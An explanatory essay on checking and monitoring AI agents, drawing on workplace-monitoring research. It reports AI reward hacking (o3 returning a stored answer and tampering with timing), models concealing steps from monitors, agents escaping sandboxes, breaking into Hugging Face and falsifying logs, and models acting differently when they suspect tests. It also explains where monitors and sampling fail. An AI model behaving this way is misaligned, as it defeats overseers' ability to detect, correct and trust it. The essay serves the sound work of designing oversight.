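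The reply also shows that diversity made the system much more reliable. A single program failed on average 700 times in a million cases, while three programs voting together failed about 40 times. The published failure counts imply that three voting programs would have failed only about once in a million cases if their failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

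*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle to writing many versions of the same program, and that people have begun experimenting with this now that language models write programs cheaply. Whether it works depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one dataset, where random choice would give 33%. In a larger dataset the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The models are old now, but this pattern gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be less correlated.

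Different models also tend to make the same mistakes in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, far above the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

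Putting these numbers straight into the formula for joint misses would be a mistake. A wrong option on an exam may mislead people as much as models, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Neither test measured how often two models overlook the same act of sabotage. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they used some models to mark others' answers. The marking models overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Similarly, a reviewer who shared the programmer's misconception would approve a faulty program.

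Copies of one model are the extreme case, but they can still be useful reviewers. A model's output varies from one run to the next, and a copy told to find faults may notice a slip that another copy made while rushing. This works well against random carelessness. A copy is much less likely to catch an error caused by a mistaken belief that training gave every copy, and even less likely to expose a deliberate fault that every copy has the same reason to hide.

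### Different models, people and fixed rules

One natural remedy is to choose checkers that are unlike the worker. An employer could have another company's model review the agent's work, ask a person to approve it, or enforce fixed rules in software. All of these can help, and the formula suggests that a less skilled checker sometimes adds more protection if it is different enough. Suppose the first check misses 5% of bad acts. As a second reviewer, a copy of the agent's own model would also miss 5%, while a less capable model would miss 20%. If the copy's misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the first check's, the two together would miss about 2.6%. If the weaker model's misses were independent of the first check's, that pair would miss only 1%.

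However, buying a model from a different company doesn't guarantee anything close to independence. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' datasets, having the same developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by less than seven percentage points, and most of the agreement remained when the developers were different. A hidden goal could be less widely shared than a factual misconception, since it might arise from one company's particular training methods, but we can't learn that from exam questions.

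A reviewing model can also rely too much on the agent's account of its own work. To prevent this, the automated check in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The check still missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

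People are more promising as second checkers because their upbringing and interests have little in common with a model's training. But their attention is limited, so an employer should ask for it sparingly. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of plans submitted for approval. Some of those plans may simply have been poor, but reading one plan is also easier than judging its hundred commands one by one. However, a plan that seems harmless can still contain a harmful command.

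A fixed rule, such as one that blocks payments to new suppliers, works the same way on the thousandth attempt as on the first, and it has no disposition to share with the agent. But it only catches harms its author foresaw. A rule that stops an agent from sending patient records abroad won't detect that the agent has changed how a program calculates drug doses.

People also loosen rules that get in their way. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules letting some commands run without approval. For 5% of users, these rules covered every command. Another 43% had given blanket permission to tools such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything.

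An employer can measure how well any two checkers work together. It could plant 1,000 known faults in the agents' work and count how many get past each checker and how many get past both. If each checker misses 50 and their misses are independent, two or three faults should get past both. If 25 do, the correlation between their misses is nearly 0.5, and looking at those 25 faults might reveal what the checkers have in common. Knight and Leveson recommended something similar for software, pointing out that hardware designers study how components fail together and change their designs accordingly.

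Such a test estimates how often both reviewers miss a typical planted fault. This estimate is a reasonable guide to the danger from careless workers, whose mistakes are more or less random. But a committed adversary who has studied the reviewers would choose a kind of fault that both miss, even if only a few of the thousand planted faults were of that kind.

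## Does watching workers make them behave?

A reviewer sees only the finished work. To learn how the worker produced it, an employer needs monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing information about what a worker does. Monitoring may reveal wrongdoing in time to limit the damage. It may also keep workers honest because they know someone could be looking. Field studies have mostly tested this second effect.

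### From the foreman to the log file

A foreman can watch only a few workers at once, so employers have long looked for devices to help monitor them. *Measuring Everything That Moves* (Marx, 1999) mentions the cash register, which rang a bell whenever a clerk opened it, and the police call box, where a patrolman had to turn a key to show his location. Time clocks stamped workers' cards as they came and went, and engineers timed their movements with stopwatches. Each device recorded very little. The call box, for example, showed that the patrolman had reached the corner but not whether he had looked down the alley.

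Telephones and computers let employers record much more. In 1987, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described three common kinds of office monitoring: automatically recording computer use, listening to staff talk to customers, and logging the time, length and destination of phone calls. According to Marx, the office's estimate suggested that several million workers a year were subject to electronic monitoring. By 1993, a communications workers' union estimated that managers were monitoring 400 million calls a year.

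Computers also record the work they are used for. *Watching You Work*, a chapter on workplace surveillance, points out that a supermarket scanner that looks up prices can also time the cashier. It describes call centres that allowed eight seconds for paperwork between calls. Bernstein's *Making Transparency Transparent* describes employers tracking emails, calendars and locations, and notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, suspecting leaks, followed some scientists' emails line by line as they wrote them.

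AI agents are easier to record than any of these workers, because software has to execute each of an agent's commands anyway and can keep a copy at almost no cost. Having somebody read the record is still expensive.

### Invented pledges at a call centre

A company that raised money for charities by telephone ran one of the best tests of whether people cheat more when they seem to be watched less. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analysed the experiment, which took place at the company's 16 call centres, in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*. Callers earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges, and the company paid it before the donors' money arrived, so a caller could earn more by inventing pledges. To discourage this, head office rang back some of the supposed donors. It deducted bad pledges from the caller's bonus and reported them to the caller and the supervisor.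 Each check cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to know how few the company could manage with.

In June 1994, the company cut the share of pledges it checked from 10% to 5% at 12 of the centres. At the other four, it raised the share to 25% but reported only some of the results. Callers there could believe that monitoring had fallen, in some weeks to nothing, although head office was checking more than before. The experiment lasted 14 weeks, and neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about it.

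Nagin and colleagues counted a pledge as suspicious if the phone number was disconnected or if the person who answered denied having pledged. On average, there were about two suspicious pledges for every 100 that head office verified. After a week in which a centre heard of no bad pledges, the rate rose by about three per 100. Smaller cuts in reported checking had a weaker effect.

The records of individual callers showed a similar pattern. For each suspicious pledge that head office found but did not report in the first week, the caller made about 1.3 suspicious pledges in the second week. Over the whole experiment the figure was about 0.5, perhaps because the callers most inclined to cheat had already reacted. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because there was no similar effect when head office failed to report cases where donors really had pledged and later changed their minds.

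Callers reacted quickly although nobody had told them the rate of checking. Nagin and colleagues calculated, under some plausible assumptions, that a caller who cheated a little had about a one in four chance of going a normal week without hearing about any suspicious pledges. The chance that three such callers would all hear about none was less than 2%, so if they compared notes and none of them had, they could guess that something had changed.

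Many callers did not take advantage of the lack of checks. At the centre that received no reports of bad pledges in the first week, the number of suspicious pledges rose in the second week for 16 of the 39 callers in the sample (41%). At the other three centres it rose for 10% to 33% of callers, so some of the increase at the unchecked centre was probably ordinary variation. Throughout the experiment, the median caller made almost no suspicious pledges, while the top 5% made several a week.

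The difference was related to how callers thought the company treated them. Just before the experiment, researchers had asked callers whether the company cared about them, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Each unreported suspicious pledge led to 0.89 more suspicious pledges the following week among callers with a better than typical opinion of the company, and 1.60 more among the rest.

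Callers who would struggle to find another job responded more strongly to getting away with a bad pledge, making 1.31 further suspicious pledges compared with 0.73 for those who thought they could easily find similar work. Nagin and colleagues had expected callers with poor job prospects to be more careful, because they had more to lose. The researchers speculated that some people have poor job prospects because they find it hard to resist immediate rewards. This is a weak test of the threat of dismissal, because a caller with only a few suspicious pledges usually lost only the bonus on them.

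Callers' opinions of their employer were not randomly assigned, so the results do not show that treating staff better would make them more honest. People who are honest anywhere may think better of their employers. The comparison by opinion also uses data from only about 150 callers over two weeks. The evidence that less visible checking led to more cheating is stronger, because the company deliberately varied the checking at different times in different centres.

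### Theft in restaurants

The call-centre experiment measured what happens when monitoring seems to disappear, whereas *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants, from five chains, that introduced more of it. The restaurants installed software that searched their sales records for signs that servers were stealing. In the most common scheme, a customer pays for a drink, and the server then moves that drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The restaurant's records show one drink sold instead of two, and the server keeps the money for the other.

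The software's designers were anxious to avoid false accusations, so they had it flag only blatant cases. Losses from these cases averaged $108 a week per restaurant, or about $7 per server. Managers who spoke to the researchers believed the true losses were considerably larger.

The software company also applied its detection method to sales from before each installation, although managers never saw those results. This let Pierce and colleagues compare flagged theft before and after installation, using restaurants that did not yet have the software to account for seasonal and other changes. The order of installation seems to have depended on the installation team's schedule, not on where theft was worst. This makes the comparison fairly convincing, though less so than if the researchers had chosen the order at random.

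Flagged theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, and drink sales by 10.5%. Average tips also rose slightly, which suggests that service did not suffer. Theft fell more in the third month than in the first, so the drop was not just a brief reaction to something new.

Most of the change came from servers who already worked there. When Pierce and colleagues followed the same people over time, they found about the same fall in theft per hour as when they compared whole restaurants. Few managers seem to have fired servers the software flagged, partly because training replacements was expensive. Many managers told staff about the new system or let the news leak. Servers with a record of flagged theft were more likely to leave, but usually not soon after a report to the manager, so most who left probably did so by choice.

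The increase in revenue is over 100 times the fall in flagged theft. One possible explanation is that the software stopped a lot of theft it could not identify. Servers may also have sold more, and the working paper suggested that those who could no longer steal worked harder for tips to make up the lost income. Some servers could have switched to schemes the software missed, but if many had done so by hiding sales, revenue would probably not have risen so much.

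The 2015 published abstract of *Cleaning House* confirms that theft fell and productivity rose, primarily because workers changed their behaviour, but it gives no percentages, so the 22% and 7% are best treated as working-paper figures. The explanation changed more than the direction of the results. According to Joe's *Week 11*, a Temple University course summary, the published analysis cast doubt on the idea that servers were making up for lost income from theft. That analysis found the results most consistent with servers believing that managers were now watching their work in general. If so, much of the gain came from servers overestimating what the software could detect.

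### When watching makes work worse

Workers who think they are being watched may also hide things that would benefit the employer. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone factory in southern China where managers could see across production floors the length of football fields. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior people at the 14,000-person site knew who they were.

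Experienced workers soon taught the students faster ways of doing their jobs, and the slower official methods to use whenever a manager came near. One task was to stick bar-coded covers onto circuit boards and scan them. The official method required workers to take each board off its rack twice. In private, they scanned the covers while they were still on the roll, and one student estimated that applying them this way was at least four times faster. Output fell when managers watched because the workers followed the rules.

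Workers told the students that explaining a better method to management was more trouble than hiding it. Managers wanted data that workers did not have, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. The open floor even made hiding easier, since workers could see managers coming and tell their rank from the colour of their hats. When visitors came, teams on some lines sent away the extra workers they were not supposed to have.

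The records were not reliable either. A whiteboard at the end of each line was meant to show how many phones the line had made that hour. One student noticed that the worker who filled it in always wrote 240, sometimes a few minutes before the hour ended. When a student asked about the numbers, the worker said that managers would complain if the actual figure differed from the target, and that the line always made enough by the end of the day.

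Bernstein then tested privacy directly by having curtains hung around some production lines. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10 to 15% and stayed higher throughout the five-month experiment. The curtains hid how the workers did their jobs, but the factory still measured what they produced. The experiment is therefore evidence against watching workers' every movement, but gives little support for abandoning checks on results.

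These workers also differed from the callers and servers in that they were paid a flat rate per shift, so working faster earned them nothing extra, and most of what they hid helped the factory meet its targets. Privacy would have given the same protection to a worker who was damaging phones. Some of the shortcuts could also have caused harm that the workers did not notice. For example, workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves and said this made no difference to quality.

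Monitoring and other controls can also offend people. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes a laboratory game in which a player acting as a worker decided how much to give up for the benefit of another player, the employer. The employer could either leave the decision open or impose a minimum. Workers gave an average of 17.5 units when the employer set a minimum of 10, compared with 23 when the employer chose not to set one. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A higher minimum recovered much of the loss, since even offended workers had to comply with it.

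This result has not held up consistently. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), a later paper with almost the same title, reports three repetitions of the experiment with 364 students. The results largely conflicted with the original, and the hidden costs were mostly small. In another experiment, they disappeared when the minimum also applied to the employer. The game tests a minimum requirement rather than surveillance, so it is at best indirect evidence about cameras and call recording.

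A 2023 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues in *Personnel Psychology* statistically combined results from 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance on average. Monitored workers reported slightly more stress, and they had better attitudes when the monitoring was more open and less invasive.

The average effect of monitoring can be close to zero even though the gains in the restaurants were large. The software there looked for theft, which the servers could stop, and the servers earned tips for better work. Counting an office worker's keystrokes gives them a reason to type more, which may not help the employer.

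### Getting what you measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this problem in a 1991 paper. Suppose a worker divides effort between two tasks, of which the employer can measure only one. Let e₁ be the effort on the measured task and e₂ the effort on the unmeasured one. If the employer pays a salary w plus b for each unit of measured effort, and the worker's cost C depends only on total effort, the worker's benefit is

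w + b × e₁ − C(e₁ + e₂).

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises the worker's pay without requiring more effort. Any b above zero therefore gives the worker a reason to drop the unmeasured task entirely. If b is zero, the worker gains nothing by neglecting either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. This assumes that people will do a reasonable day's work for a salary, as many will. A plain salary can then be better than a bonus, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

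Suppose a hospital's computer support desk pays technicians a $2 bonus for each problem they close. A problem takes 20 minutes if the technician makes sure it is fixed, and 10 minutes otherwise. In an eight-hour day, a careful technician earns a bonus of $48 and a careless one earns $96. The count of closed problems is already accurate, so improving it would not help. The hospital could call some of the nurses who reported the problems, which would also measure the second task, making sure that problems are fixed.

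Real workers rarely go as far as the formula suggests, because many care about doing the job properly. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and Gneezy found in laboratory and field experiments that paying by the piece can increase both quantity and quality when workers are unsure how closely the employer is checking. Workers take the payment scheme as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring. The benefit depends on workers believing that they are being monitored well, and the callers in the fundraising experiment worked out within about a week that nobody seemed to be checking.

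Nagin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the call centres. A larger bonus encourages callers to win more pledges but also to invent them. In their model, a company could pay the full bonus and check no calls if all its callers had strong consciences. Otherwise, it has to check some calls and pay a smaller bonus.

Workers can also game a measure by satisfying it without achieving its purpose. *Watching You Work* describes a call centre that disciplined staff who refused an incoming call while they were still writing up the last one. Staff learned to keep the customer on the line while they wrote their notes. They always appeared available in the figures, but customers wasted time on finished calls.

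The same chapter describes nurses who delayed recording that patients had gone home so that the hospital would not immediately send them new patients. The hospital introduced wristbands that automatically reported when they left the building, but some nurses took them off patients and left them in the rooms. This made the hospital's records wrong, but the nurses did it to have more time for each patient, so gaming a measure does not always mean that a worker is lazy or greedy.

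Measures are harder to game when the evidence comes from someone other than the worker. A fundraiser could invent a pledge but could not easily control what the supposed donor would say on the phone. The phone factory's whiteboard was much weaker evidence, because a member of the line filled it in. For the same reason, the reconciliation step in a well-run purchase has somebody outside the transaction count the laptops.

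### Monitoring AI agents

Some of the harms of monitoring people probably matter much less for AI agents. An agent has no private life to intrude on, and there is little reason to expect that logging all its commands would cause the stress that Ravid and colleagues found. Monitoring might still cause something like resentment, because language models learn from human writing and could imitate an employee who feels distrusted. An organisation could test this by giving agents the same tasks with and without a notice that someone is monitoring them. Until someone shows such an effect, the possibility of resentment is a poor reason not to record what an agent does.

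Callers at the fundraising company who thought well of their employer cheated less when the checks seemed to lapse, but an organisation cannot assume that treating an AI agent considerately will give it a similar reason to behave.

The workers Bernstein studied hid useful shortcuts because managers punished departures from the official method. Training can create a similar problem in AI models. If a developer penalises a model whenever its visible record shows a forbidden step, the model may learn either to avoid the step or to leave it out of the record. Researchers have found that models trained against a monitor can learn to conceal what the monitor penalises. Developers therefore have reason to keep some monitoring separate from training, so that at least one record of the model's behaviour has not been used to train it.

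Gaming transfers to AI much more directly, because training depends on measures. An employer who distrusts a measure can pay a salary instead, but reinforcement learning works by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score, so a developer who uses it has to score something. If the score counts how many tests a program passes, training favours passing the tests, whether or not the program does what its users need. The reward is then b × e₁, with no salary or professional pride to sustain effort on the other task.

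METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a clear example in 2025. It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a standard calculation. The model's program found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with how the software measured time. The program passed the test but would not have worked outside it, where there would have been no stored answer to find.

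A hospital that uses agents to fix its software could make similar mistakes if it judged them by the number of problems closed. It would do better to ask the nurses whether the booking system now works, or to run tests the agents have never seen and cannot change. These checks take more effort than reading a dashboard, so the hospital might apply them to only a sample of the work. A random sample is enough to estimate how often agents game the measure, if the checks can recognise gaming.

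Agents may also work out when nobody is checking. The fundraisers needed only to compare results with a few colleagues and notice missing deductions. Thousands of agents that read and write the same files could compare far more results, if their instructions or training led them to do so. Telling agents about every fault helps them correct mistakes, but it also gives them information about which faults the monitoring finds. Similarly, the fundraising company's weekly reports discouraged cheating but also let fundraisers guess the rate of checking.

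The field studies are mostly about opportunists. The callers wanted a bigger bonus and the servers wanted extra cash, and both groups offended often enough for researchers to measure a change within weeks. Even the worst servers could stop stealing and keep a job that paid tips. These findings don't show how a committed adversary would behave.

Suppose a caller had joined the fundraising company to steal its donor list. This caller would have had no reason to invent pledges and would have wanted a clean record to avoid attention. Head office could have called back every donor and confirmed every pledge without detecting the theft. To catch it, head office would have had to monitor who copied the list. Similarly, an AI agent that intended to leak patient records could do excellent work on every task the hospital measured, so high scores would not be evidence that the records were safe.

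## What is monitoring worth when the worker cannot be punished?

The callers and restaurant servers who behaved better under monitoring had bonuses and jobs to lose. Monitoring deters a worker only if the worker expects both to be caught and to lose something as a result. An organisation can record an AI agent's actions more easily than a person's, but it is much less clear how it could make the agent lose anything.

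### The economics of deterrence

The opportunist's calculation goes back to Becker's *Crime and punishment* (1968), which analysed how much a government should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. The same reasoning applies to employers. A clerk who would lose $20,000 if caught will pass up a gain of $1,000 only if the chance of detection exceeds 5%. An employer who catches only 2% of offences would need a penalty above $50,000 to deter the same offence.

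Taken literally, this makes monitoring look like a waste of money, because an employer could check almost nothing and threaten a terrible punishment instead. A $1 million penalty would deter the clerk even if the chance of detection were barely above 0.1%. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* considers why employers monitor their staff anyway. One obvious reason is that they can't impose such penalties. The worst most of them can do on their own is dismiss someone. People also respond more to the certainty of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment, according to research on human offenders cited in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026).

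Small penalties can backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, because they treated the fine as the price of a longer stay.

Dismissal is a penalty only if the job is better than the alternative. If every firm paid the same and jobs were plentiful, a worker fired on Friday could start an identical job on Monday. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, used this to explain why wages do not fall until everyone has work. Each firm pays extra to make its jobs worth keeping. Once all firms do so, they hire fewer people, and the prospect of a long search for work makes dismissal costly. Slightly rearranged, the condition for honest effort in Acemoglu's *Efficiency Wages* (2024), a set of lecture notes, is

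w ≥ z + e + (r + b/u) × e/q.

Here w is the yearly wage, z is what a person gets while unemployed, and e is the worker's cost of effort, in money. The interest rate r measures the worker's impatience, b is the rate at which jobs end for reasons other than shirking, u is the unemployment rate, and q is the average number of times a year the employer would catch a constant shirker.

Suppose z is $20,000, e is $5,000, r is 5%, b is 10% and u is 5%. If the employer would catch a shirker once a year, the wage has to be at least $35,250. Catching shirkers twice as often lowers it to $30,125. Doubling unemployment instead lowers it to $30,250, because a fired worker then takes longer to find another job. Monitoring and pay are therefore partly substitutes, and an employer can choose the cheaper mixture.

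In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) applied similar reasoning to officials who could take bribes. They proposed paying officials enough to make the job worth more than the bribes, and recovering the expense through an entrance fee. The fee works like a bond, which officials get back when they retire honestly and forfeit if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, the bond would have to exceed $20,000 to deter a $1,000 bribe.

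Few new clerks have $20,000 to hand over, and an employer holding the bond might be tempted to invent an offence. Firms can instead hold back part of a worker's pay until later, for example as a pension, but new workers have built up little to lose. Akerlof and Katz found that, in a variety of simplified cases, paying higher wages costs a firm less than tolerating shirking in those early years.

### What could an AI agent lose?

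An AI agent has no savings to post as a bond and no wage to lose if it is dismissed. It may have a reputation among customers, but the developer gets the benefit. Prison has no clear equivalent. An organisation could still withdraw the agent from use, or the developer could retrain it to change its goals. Whether either prospect would deter the agent depends on its goals.

An agent that aims to leak a hospital's patient records loses nothing if it is withdrawn afterwards, because it has already achieved its aim. An agent that wants to keep influencing the hospital's purchases for years has more to lose, so it might behave well if it expected detection. But developers replace models often, so it might expect to be withdrawn within months anyway. It would lose even less if it thought its successor would share its goals. An agent that wants only a high score on its current task may not care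 what happens next week.

Retraining could be a serious loss to an agent with long-term goals, since the retrained model might no longer pursue them. That also gives the agent a strong reason to hide its goals, so the threat of retraining may lead it to hide them better instead of behaving better. An organisation that doesn't know the agent's goals can't tell which response to expect.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested punishment in a simulated town where AI agents, all running on a Grok model, could steal, throw punches and set fire to buildings. Agents could report crimes, and the town sanctioned an agent when there was proof against it. In one of the four studies, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Better proof seemed to help with the other agents.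 When reports could draw on a signed record of every action, 92% led to proof, compared with 42% when they relied on witnesses. The runs with the signed record also had fewer crimes in four of five matched pairs.

The main offender's instructions had encouraged its behaviour, so this is weak evidence about AI agents in general. It does show that an organisation can punish an agent repeatedly without changing what it does. In the same project, software designed to block criminal commands stopped all 341 attempts in 18 runs. Two of the three researchers had designed the underlying protocol, but the result is unsurprising because the software blocked the commands before they took effect.

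Telling an agent that someone is guarding against misconduct has mixed effects. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested such a cue in a study of cheating by language models. Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43%. The cue had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen, although in an earlier part of the study their explanations of why they would refuse to misbehave had mentioned deterrence most often. Asking an agent therefore can't establish whether a threat works.

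Developers can also penalize a model by lowering its score when they catch it misbehaving during training. Unlike deterrence, this changes the model whether or not it expects the penalty. But the chance of detection still matters. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 10% of concealed cheating. After the developer introduces a penalty, the model learns to work honestly on tasks it can solve and to cheat secretly on those it can't. If the developer also gives a large enough reward for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, the model learns to report it.

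Checking more often may help too. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent audits curb exploitation of flawed scoring, though mostly in models with one or two billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

### Paying AI systems to cooperate

If an agent has nothing to lose, an organisation could offer it a reward that it would lose by misbehaving. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes this for misaligned AI systems that hide their goals but have little chance of seizing control. The developer would promise a donation to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. In return, the AI might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging research or point out security holes. The foundation would hold most of the money until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. If it had, the AI could spend the money on anything harmless.

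The money works like Becker and Stigler's bond, except that the employer provides it. The delay also makes detection more likely. Suppose current methods would catch an act of sabotage 2% of the time, but in ten years investigators with better tools will catch it 60% of the time. To deter the sabotage, a payment that depends on today's checks must be worth more than 50 times the AI's gain, while one that depends on the later investigation needs to be worth only about 1.7 times the gain, if the AI is patient.

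An AI might accept payment to cooperate because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research argues that an early misaligned system should expect more capable successors to replace it, and those successors may have different goals. It therefore has little chance of getting what it wants by force. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests trying to train AI systems to dislike risk, so that modest payments would be enough to win their cooperation if they turn out to be misaligned. Such a system might prefer a certain $100 to a 1% chance of $1 million. Promises of small payments are also more credible, because they cost the developer little to keep and it can build a record of keeping them.

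Even so, an AI could reasonably doubt the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans have so much control over what an AI remembers and reads that it may struggle to tell a real promise from a false one. It also can't sue for payment, because it is not a legal person. The foundation is meant to solve this by having trustees who can make contracts on the AI's behalf. A harder problem, raised in a comment published with *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, is that a company can't guarantee it will have the power to keep a promise about the distant future. Making such promises could damage the credibility of all its other promises.

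The developer also has reasons for doubt. It can check a security hole that the AI points out, but it can't immediately check a promise never to sabotage anything. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* discusses this and several other obstacles. A company may lack the authority to offer what the AI wants. If AI improves very quickly, little time may pass between systems that are easy to control without a deal and systems too powerful to accept one. An AI may also pursue different goals in different contexts, though the article does not treat this as ruling out simple deals.

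Payment can create bad incentives. An agent rewarded for every fault it reveals has a reason to plant faults, and an agent with no hidden goals might claim to have some. Redwood Research would pay only AIs that really were scheming and able to help, so the developer would have to identify them. The most practical deals are probably those whose results people can check soon, such as paying for information about a weakness that existed before the agent arrived. These deals would add to other safeguards but couldn't replace them, since nobody yet knows whether a misaligned agent would want what the developer can offer.

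### Monitoring without punishment

Deterrence is only one use of monitoring. An employer who catches a clerk falsifying a payment can also stop the payment, take away the clerk's access, and find out how the clerk got past the earlier checks. These measures don't depend on whether the clerk minds getting caught, so they can work for AI agents too.

Stopping an act requires a person or program to notice it in time. A bank that holds large transfers for a day can review them that afternoon, but an afternoon review would be too late to save a database that an agent deleted in two seconds. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later assessment that the monitoring it now uses, which was not running at the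 time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's estimate of its own system, but a day's warning would have helped even if the agents did not care about punishment.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's current monitoring system, which combines several layers of automated checks with a human response so that people can intervene before an incident gets worse. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review.

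A fair employer needs good evidence before dismissing a person, who may have a family to support, but an organisation can pause an AI agent on suspicion alone. If the suspicion is wrong, the organisation loses only some work.

Catching one copy of a model misbehaving is also evidence about every other copy, which has no parallel among human workers. If a hospital finds that one nurse has sold patient records, it learns little about the other nurses. Suppose the hospital runs 2,000 copies of one AI model and catches one sending records to an outside address. Another copy with the same instructions and files would probably do the same, since it has the same weights. The hospital can pause all 2,000, search their logs for similar messages, and rerun the case with small changes to find out what triggered the behavior.

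The other 1,999 copies may not have misbehaved. In the simulated town, all the agents used the same model, yet one committed nearly all the crimes, partly because of its instructions. The hospital should still assume that the other copies could misbehave in the same way as the first in similar circumstances, and find out how common those circumstances are.

Acting on this evidence may be expensive. Withdrawing a model that does most of a company's programming would be like sending home most of its programmers, so managers will be tempted to treat an incident as a fluke. A company could reduce this temptation by keeping a different model ready to take over essential work.

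Learning what went wrong depends on evidence that the agent could not alter. According to Henry, investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify or delete these records, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some small falsification. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. An organisation that wants to learn from an incident should therefore store its logs where agents can't change them and keep a copy of the model.

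### How many acts to review

A company can seldom afford to have people review everything its agents do, so it has to choose a sample. If it reviews a share s of all acts at random, and its reviewers recognise every bad act they see, the chance of catching at least one of n bad acts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Number of bad acts | 1% reviewed | 10% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
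| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Reviewing 10% of acts works well against frequent wrongdoing. It gives an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 bad acts, but only a 10% chance of catching a single decisive one. Real reviewers do worse, partly because people overlook rare things. If they recognise only half the bad acts they see, these chances fall to 64% and 5%.

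The 88% chance of catching at least one falsified payment is more useful when the workers are copies of one model. If 20 clerks each falsify one payment, reviewing 10% of payments will catch two of them on average, and the other 18 will keep their jobs. If the workers are instead 20 copies of a model, catching any one gives the company reason to suspend them all.

However, an agent may do harm before it is first caught. If reviewers check a random 10% of acts, an agent that keeps misbehaving will get away with nine bad acts on average. A company can absorb nine false expense claims of $50, but it should review every act that could destroy its customers' data and sample only the rest. An adversary will look for a damaging act that the company failed to mark for review.

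Models may also behave differently when they believe they are being tested, so good behaviour in a staged test is weaker evidence than it appears. Random review of real work has an advantage here because the company can pick the sample after the work is finished, so an agent cannot know in advance which acts will be checked.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Developers can measure the activity inside a model as it works, but the measurements are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to translate these numbers into text. One language model describes the numbers in words, and another tries to recover them from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the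 description has to carry information about the original numbers.

Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings by other methods. This check was sensible because the training rewards recovering the numbers accurately and does not directly reward true descriptions.

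An earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Henry also describes, shows why such beliefs matter. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity that they thought carried this suspicion, the model usually misbehaved in 0 to 5% of scenarios, and in up to 8 or 9% under some settings. Random changes to its activity had no such effect. Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles, which is more reassuring than deliberate deception, but the original score of zero still made the model look safer than it was.

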